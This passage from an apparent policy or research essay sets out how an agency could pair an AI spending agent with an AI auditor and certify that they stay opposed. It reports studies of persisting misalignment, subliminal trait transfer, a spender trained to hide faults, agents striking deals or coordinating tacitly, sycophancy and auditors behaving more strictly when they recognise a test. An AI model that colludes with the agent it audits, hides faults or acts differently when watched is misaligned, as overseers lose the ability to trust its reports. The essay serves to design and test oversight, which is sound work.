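They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining text is a million times larger than the auditor's examples, which is realistic, the new data should disturb what the model learned from the examples roughly a million times as much as what it learned from pretraining.

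That figure shouldn't be taken literally. The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical pattern, and it describes a model that has learned from all three datasets together, whereas an agency would train on them one after another. But experiments on models of several types and sizes agreed with the general picture. When Ji and colleagues trained fine-tuned models further, performance fell quickly at first and then much more slowly once the models were back near their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, so a government's model might be more elastic than the ones they tested.

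Elasticity would pull both offices, the spender and the auditor, back towards a common starting point. An office's own training should also fade before the developer's post-training, because the office used less data. The loss may go unnoticed, as with a forgotten adapter.

### Traits that survive out of sight

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuned traits can be hard to remove. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then trained it on growing amounts of ordinary helpful and harmless dialogue. Misalignment on standard test questions fell as they added more dialogue, but when a prompt had a coding context like that of the original training, misalignment persisted even after the largest amount. They found the same pattern with two unrelated sources of harmless data.

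The two findings are compatible if later training mostly changes behaviour in the contexts it covers. The dialogues improved the model's behaviour in everyday conversation but contained little that resembled the insecure code. Elasticity would then apply to traits that appear in the contexts later training covers, while a trait tied to a different context could stay much as it was.

The auditor's habits are tied to invoices and to its own prompt, so unrelated training may not affect them. New training on invoices is more likely to overwrite them, so the agency should mix some of the original audit examples into any such training. It should also test the auditor under that prompt, because the habits might not appear in ordinary conversation even if the auditor still has them.

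The same persistence is dangerous in the spender. If an agency trained a spender to hide faults, perhaps as an opponent for the auditor, and then tried to reform it with honest examples, the spender might pass every general test of honesty and still hide faults when it handled payments. This is another reason to delete such a spender instead of reforming it.

### Learning from the other office's output

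Retraining on examples from the other office carries another risk, because the examples may pass on that office's traits in ways a reader can't see. OpenAI's goblins were visible in the reused replies that probably helped to spread them. But in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass between models through data with no visible connection to it.

Researchers prompted a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still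 gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time. Students of harmless teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Showing a model the same numbers in its prompt, instead of training it on them, did not pass on the trait.

Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why a shared base matters. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the training text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If a student starts from the same base model and learns to copy the teacher by reducing the squared error between their outputs, its first step is in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and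 columns exchanged. The dot product of that step with the teacher's change is

d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²,

which can never be negative. So the student doesn't move away from the teacher, and it usually moves at least slightly towards it, whatever the text is about. A student with a different base model has no such guarantee, because the same change in weights would do something else in it.

Two offices made from one base model have the shared starting point that this requires. Suppose an agency trains a new auditor on 10,000 invoice summaries by the spending agent, because they are tidy and contain no opinions. The auditor might also pick up some of the spender's preference for quick payment. Training the spender on old audit reports could do the reverse. Each exchange of training data would make the offices more alike, and reading the data more carefully wouldn't prevent it, since the trait isn't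 visible in the text. The proof covers one small training step by a student that starts at the base model, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be for offices that have already diverged.

Agents can still read each other's work while doing their jobs, because reading doesn't change their weights, but long exchanges may cause the imitation that Li and colleagues found. The agency should train each agent on examples written by people, by earlier agents in the same office, or by a model with a different base. Examples from the auditor's own past might help preserve its character, as long as the base model stays the same.

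### When the provider replaces the base model

An agency that rents a model may have little control over when the provider retires it. The replacement could differ in every respect that made the old offices work, in which case the agency would have to rebuild much of the arrangement.

| What the agency has | What to do with a new base model |
|---|---|
| Role prompts | Keep the text, but test again whether the agents show their assigned values from the first case |
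| Fine-tuned weights and adapters | Train again from the new base |
| Training examples and cases with known faults | Keep, and remove any that encourage habits the new model already has in excess |
| Frozen copies that keep training from changing other roles | Make again from the new model |
| An Assistant Axis and any caps on activity | Compute again |
| Reminders and limits on session length | Measure drift again and adjust |

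An adapter consists of changes to particular weights, so it can't be carried over to a model with different weights. The training examples can be reused, but a new model will learn from them mainly what they visibly contain. If the old auditor wrote them, any disposition they passed between copies of the old model without stating it will probably not reach the new one. The agency should therefore make sure the examples show the auditor's priorities openly, through cases where it delays a payment and explains why.

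The same prompt may not produce the same difference on another model. Liang and colleagues gave their openness and conservation statements to two cheaper Claude models. On Sonnet, the gap between the two groups was about 86,000 points, larger than on Opus, but on Haiku the groups scored about the same. Drift also varied widely among Claude models, from almost nothing in Opus 4.1 to 0.83 in Haiku 4.5 on Ding and colleagues' four-point scale. Willingness to bargain can also change between versions, as when Opus 5.5 rejected the cartels that Opus 5 had joined.

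If the provider allows it, the agency should replace one office's model at a time, starting with the auditor, and run the old and new auditors on the same invoices for a few weeks. Without this overlap, the agency could not tell whether a fall in reported faults meant that the spending office had improved or that the new auditor was more lenient. During the overlap, the spender and the new auditor would also have different base models, and so perhaps fewer blind spots in common.

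## Testing whether the two offices are opposed

When the agency sets up the two offices, somebody has to certify that they are opposed, and do so again whenever a prompt, a set of weights or the base model changes. Reading the role prompts and audit reports isn't enough, because both can sound opposed while the agents favour the same outcomes. A better method is to give both agents the same choices, count how often they disagree, and compare that with how often two copies of the model disagree when neither has a role.

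### Measuring the opposition

The certifier first writes pairs of outcomes. For example, in one outcome a supplier gets paid today and nobody asks why the spending office split the order in two. In the other, the supplier waits a week while the office explains the split. The certifier then asks both agents which outcome is better for the public body. If the certifier asked what each agent would do, the answers would differ just because the offices have different jobs.

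Some pairs are contested, meaning the two roles give reasons to choose differently. Others are about unrelated matters, such as the layout of a report. The five criteria for a rival interest include conduct in unforeseen cases, so many of the contested pairs should involve faults that neither prompt mentions. Someone who hasn't read the prompts should write these pairs and note in advance which outcome an auditor ought to prefer. Each agent sees every pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever option comes first.

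The measure is then

opposition = (share of contested pairs on which the offices disagree) − (share on which two unprompted copies disagree).

In an illustrative example with 200 contested pairs, the offices disagree on 40% and the unprompted copies on 10%, so the opposition is 30 points. If we treat the two samples as independent, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.041,

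or about 4 points, and the true figure probably lies between 22 and 38.

The samples aren't independent, because the offices and the unprompted copies answer the same pairs. Calculating the difference pair by pair therefore usually lowers its standard error. If the copies disagree only on pairs where the offices also disagree, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this question-by-question method.

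Repetition has the opposite effect. A certifier might write 40 situations and word each one five ways, but five wordings of one situation provide little more information than one. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, standard errors that account for repeated questions can be more than three times the usual ones. At three times the size, the range in the example would run from about 6 to 54 points. Writing 200 different situations is safer. Otherwise, the certifier can estimate the error by resampling whole situations, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with whole questions.

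Identical copies disagree because models choose their words partly at random, and a role can add to the randomness. Costa and Vicente found that even harmless fine-tuning made models' answers less consistent. Suppose that on some pair the auditor prefers disclosure with probability a and the spender with probability s. They disagree with probability

a(1 − s) + s(1 − a).

If a and s are both 0.72, the offices disagree 40% of the time even though they lean the same way. To rule this out, the certifier can run a second copy of each office. Two auditors disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two spenders with probability 2s(1 − s). Subtracting the average of these from the disagreement between the offices leaves (a − s)², which is zero only when a and s are equal. If the offices disagree on 40% of the pairs, while two auditors disagree on 8% and two spenders on 12%, the disagreement between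 the offices is 30 points above the average within them.

The auditor must also prefer disclosure in nearly all the disputed pairs. On unrelated pairs, the offices should disagree about as often as the unprompted copies do. If they disagree on 40% of those too, the roles have produced two characters who clash over nearly everything. The certifier should decide beforehand how small a gap counts as none, since a small test can easily miss a real gap. With 200 unrelated pairs and disagreement near 10%, the standard error of the gap is 3 points, barely small enough to show that the gap is under 5 points.

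If the agency has made its spender honest, the certifier should report the disclosure pairs separately from the delay pairs, because the delay pairs could account for all 30 points.

### Repeating the test under pressure

The certifier then repeats the contested pairs in four other conditions.

Removing both role prompts shows what the weights contribute to the opposition. If the offices differed only in their prompts, they are now two copies of one model, and their opposition should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the test is faulty. Fine-tuned offices may keep some of their opposition.

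The certifier repeats the questions after a long run that includes several hundred invoices and the usual messages between the offices. It is best to question a saved copy of each agent, so that the test doesn't become part of the working agent's history. Low opposition on the first day means the setup failed to instantiate rival interests, while a later fall means the agents failed to retain them.

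The certifier gives the auditor's opposition a consequence that the default persona would mind, such as a school going without heating while the auditor waits for an explanation. The consequence can grow in steps, from one cold morning to a month without heating. Economists use a similar format called a price list, which *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts for language models. The certifier records the step at which the auditor gives way and compares it with the step at which an unprompted copy does. An auditor that never gives way isn't ideal either, since it would close a school over a minor error such as a missing stamp.

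In the last condition, the spending agent offers the auditor something in return for dropping a finding. The offer should appeal to something the auditor's prompt tells it to value, such as quick replies to its other queries, and should differ from any offer used in the auditor's training. Reading the messages between the offices can't replace this test, because copies of one model can coordinate without an explicit agreement, as Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) found in *More than Independent*.

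The table gives illustrative results for six arrangements, in points of opposition.

| First day | Prompts removed | After a long run | When costly | When offered a deal | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 29 | 27 | 28 | Training has built the opposition into the weights |
| 30 | 0 | 29 | 27 | 28 | The prompts sustain the opposition while they stay in place |
| 30 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 28 | The opposition fades as the work goes on |
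| 30 | 0 | 29 | 5 | 28 | The default persona takes over when the stakes rise |
| 30 | 0 | 29 | 27 | 4 | The roles leave room for a bargain |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | The agents never took on opposed roles |

Opposition that depends on prompts can still work as long as somebody protects the prompts. Opposition that disappears when objecting has a downside, such as delay, is a more serious problem, because a spending agent could avoid scrutiny by calling every payment urgent. If the auditor accepts deals, the agency needs to change the auditor's goal, since a sterner prompt probably won't help.

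A fall in opposition can come from either office, so the certifier should check which agent changed. If the spender starts to prefer disclosure when the stakes are high, opposition falls but the public is better off. A small fall, such as from 30 to 25, could easily be chance, because the difference between two of these results has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The certifier would need about 1,000 pairs to reduce that error to 2.5 points.

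### The swap test

When two offices differ in both weights and prompts, the certifier can find out which difference makes them opposed by running the auditor's weights and the spender's weights under each office's prompt. These illustrative figures give the share of contested pairs on which each of the four combinations prefers disclosure.

| | Auditor's prompt | Spender's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's weights | 80% | 70% |
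| Spender's weights | 50% | 40% |

Changing the weights shifts the result by 30 points under either prompt, while changing the prompt shifts it by 10 with either set of weights. Most of the difference therefore comes from the weights and should remain after a careless edit to the prompt. If the figures had been reversed, the agency would have gained little from training.

The effects of the training and the prompt can also depend on each other. Suppose the model favors disclosure 80% of the time with the auditor's weights and the auditor's prompt, and 45% of the time with each of the other three combinations. Then neither the training nor the prompt has an effect alone. We would expect this from training that ties a habit to one prompt, such as the goblin habit that Zhao and colleagues confined almost entirely to its training prompt.

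In other experiments, the weights have affected behavior more than the prompt. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that a strict-grader prompt added up to 20 points to the average error on computer-science exams of models that had not been fine-tuned. Once models were fine-tuned on human grades, the same prompt barely affected them. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers in civic meetings, reports that fine-tuned models kept their personas under simplified prompts, while models without fine-tuning needed detailed ones. An agency that rewrites a fine-tuned auditor's prompt to make the auditor more lenient might therefore see almost no change.

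### Whether stated preferences can be trusted

So far the test relies on what the agents say they prefer. The method resembles that of Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome a score μ and a variance σ², fitted so that the probability of choosing x over y was

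P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of a point. If x scores 1 higher than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The scores fitted the choices better in larger models. The largest models also had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also found that more capable models had more similar scores, whoever had built them. If the same is true of audit matters, buying the auditor's model from another developer wouldn't create much opposition.

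Later work found these preferences less solid. GPT-4o had seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that the model valued lives equally when it could give a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models were asked for their preferences and answered that two options were equal or that it depended between 48.2% and 100% of the time when those answers were allowed. The certifier should allow such answers and count them separately, or indifference will look like a dispute.

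Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed this test, although the models nearly always ranked the versions correctly when they compared them directly. The best model reached 80.1%, and larger models weren't reliably more coherent. A certifier can add the same check to the audit pairs by raising the missing sum from $1,000 to $100,000. An auditor that would hold a payment because $1,000 is missing should also hold it when $100,000 is missing.

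The surrounding task can also change a model's answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another varied by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair. Asking the bare question with no task also produced distinctive answers, so it wasn't a neutral baseline. The certifier should therefore put the pairs inside the office's ordinary files and forms.

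An auditor also has to search for faults, and a stated preference for exposing them may not make it try harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out which outcomes seven models preferred. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. AI judges that couldn't see this promise favoured work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons.

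*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently models worked on a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it, so preferences may sometimes affect effort. The certifier can check this directly by planting faults in a batch and counting how many the auditor finds with and without its role.

Agents may also act on different values from those their models' answers suggest. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict implicitly. An agent used tools to work through each task, and another model scored its actions. Four models' priorities differed sharply between multiple-choice questions and matching tasks. A model's answers about its values therefore can't establish which values an agent built on it will act on.

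The 14 models in the main study behaved alike in many ways. Privacy, for example, ranked last or second to last among 14 everyday values in every model. The harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its work, often changed an agent's values about as much as switching to another model family. Its effect was also hard to predict. For example, moving to the Codex harness lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness but raised Kimi K2.5's.

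If the auditor and the spender run in different harnesses, some of their opposition may come from the software and disappear with an upgrade. The swap test should then exchange the harnesses too. An agency can also use the harness to strengthen a role. Dong and colleagues tried to make three agents rank five values in a chosen order. The agents put an average of 1.3 values in the right place when given a prompt, and 3.7 when given a skill, which is a set of instructions built into the harness. The second figure uses each agent's best harness, so it somewhat overstates how well skills work.

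Paired choices are still useful because the certifier is looking for a difference between two agents in one setting, so a bias that affects both equally should mostly cancel out. But offices that pass should be tested again on actual files, with the certifier recording whether each agent pays, holds or reports.

### False positives

Scorers should see only each office's decisions, because tone can make an office look opposed when its choices aren't. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" was enough to win 61.2% of comparisons. A grand job title might likewise improve an auditor's reports without making it favor disclosure more.

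A certifier with access to the weights can also probe the model's internals. The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on the default persona's choices scored harmless replies above harmful ones under that persona, and reversed the order under the cruel character. A similar formula based only on the text's content did not reverse the order. A probe might therefore show whether an auditor rates exposed faults above hidden ones, though they didn't test office roles.

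The test can also mislead if agents try to agree with the questioner. An auditor may choose disclosure because the certifier clearly wants it to, and a spender may choose speed because it has guessed the test's purpose. Carro and colleagues' debaters often switched to the judge's side once they had a description of the judge. To check for this, the certifier can present the same pairs as questions from a minister who wants suppliers paid, from a legislator who wants waste exposed, and with no questioner identified. If an agent's choices change to suit the questioner, the opposition in the original test may have come from the way the certifier asked.

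Awareness of being tested is harder to remove. Andon Labs' agents often recognised that they were in a simulation, and an auditor that recognises a test may be stricter than usual. The certifier can plant faulty payments in normal batches, with a person ready to stop any money from leaving, and compare the results with a batch labelled as a test. If the auditor catches 90% of the faults in the labelled batch and 60% in the others, the certifier should report the lower figure on the certificate. A small gap is only weak reassurance, because the agent may have recognised that the faults in the normal batches were planted too.

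### Predicting conduct in new settings

No test covers every situation the offices will face, so the certifier has to estimate how they will behave in the rest. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how well various methods make this kind of estimate. They strengthened 24 traits, one at a time, in three models, and recorded the side effects on the other traits. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of prediction and the side effects of fine-tuning on examples, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

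| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Prompting the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

Prompting a model for a trait predicted the effects of training better than the model's own predictions did. An agency could therefore get a rough preview of a trained auditor by first prompting a copy for the same trait, but it shouldn't rely on asking the model how training will change it. One unwelcome side effect was that training for cooperation, which sounds suitable for two offices that share files, made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

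Much of the change had little to do with the trait being trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average side effect moved the model towards its pretrained version. Two fine-tuned offices may therefore change in ways that neither set of examples was meant to produce. Hunter and colleagues measured such changes by also training models on examples meant to teach no particular trait. A certifier can likewise compare the fine-tuned offices with two copies trained on neutral office material, as well as with two untouched copies.

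Predictions can be more accurate for a single trait. Mukherjee and colleagues' straight-line fits typically explained 94% of the variation in flattery outside the trained subject, and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice, when tested on models not used to fit them. But to use this method, an agency would first have to measure the trait in both subjects on several other models.

The effects of a prompt may not carry over to a new wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured 57 persona attributes in small open models. When they reworded the prompts, fresh estimates outperformed the old ones in all six pairs of models they tested. Changing the examples or the country often affected the old estimates less. A certificate should therefore name the exact prompts, weights and harnesses it covers, and lapse when any of them changes.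 Retesting can build on the old estimates, since updating them with 64 new questions per attribute typically worked better than reusing them unchanged.
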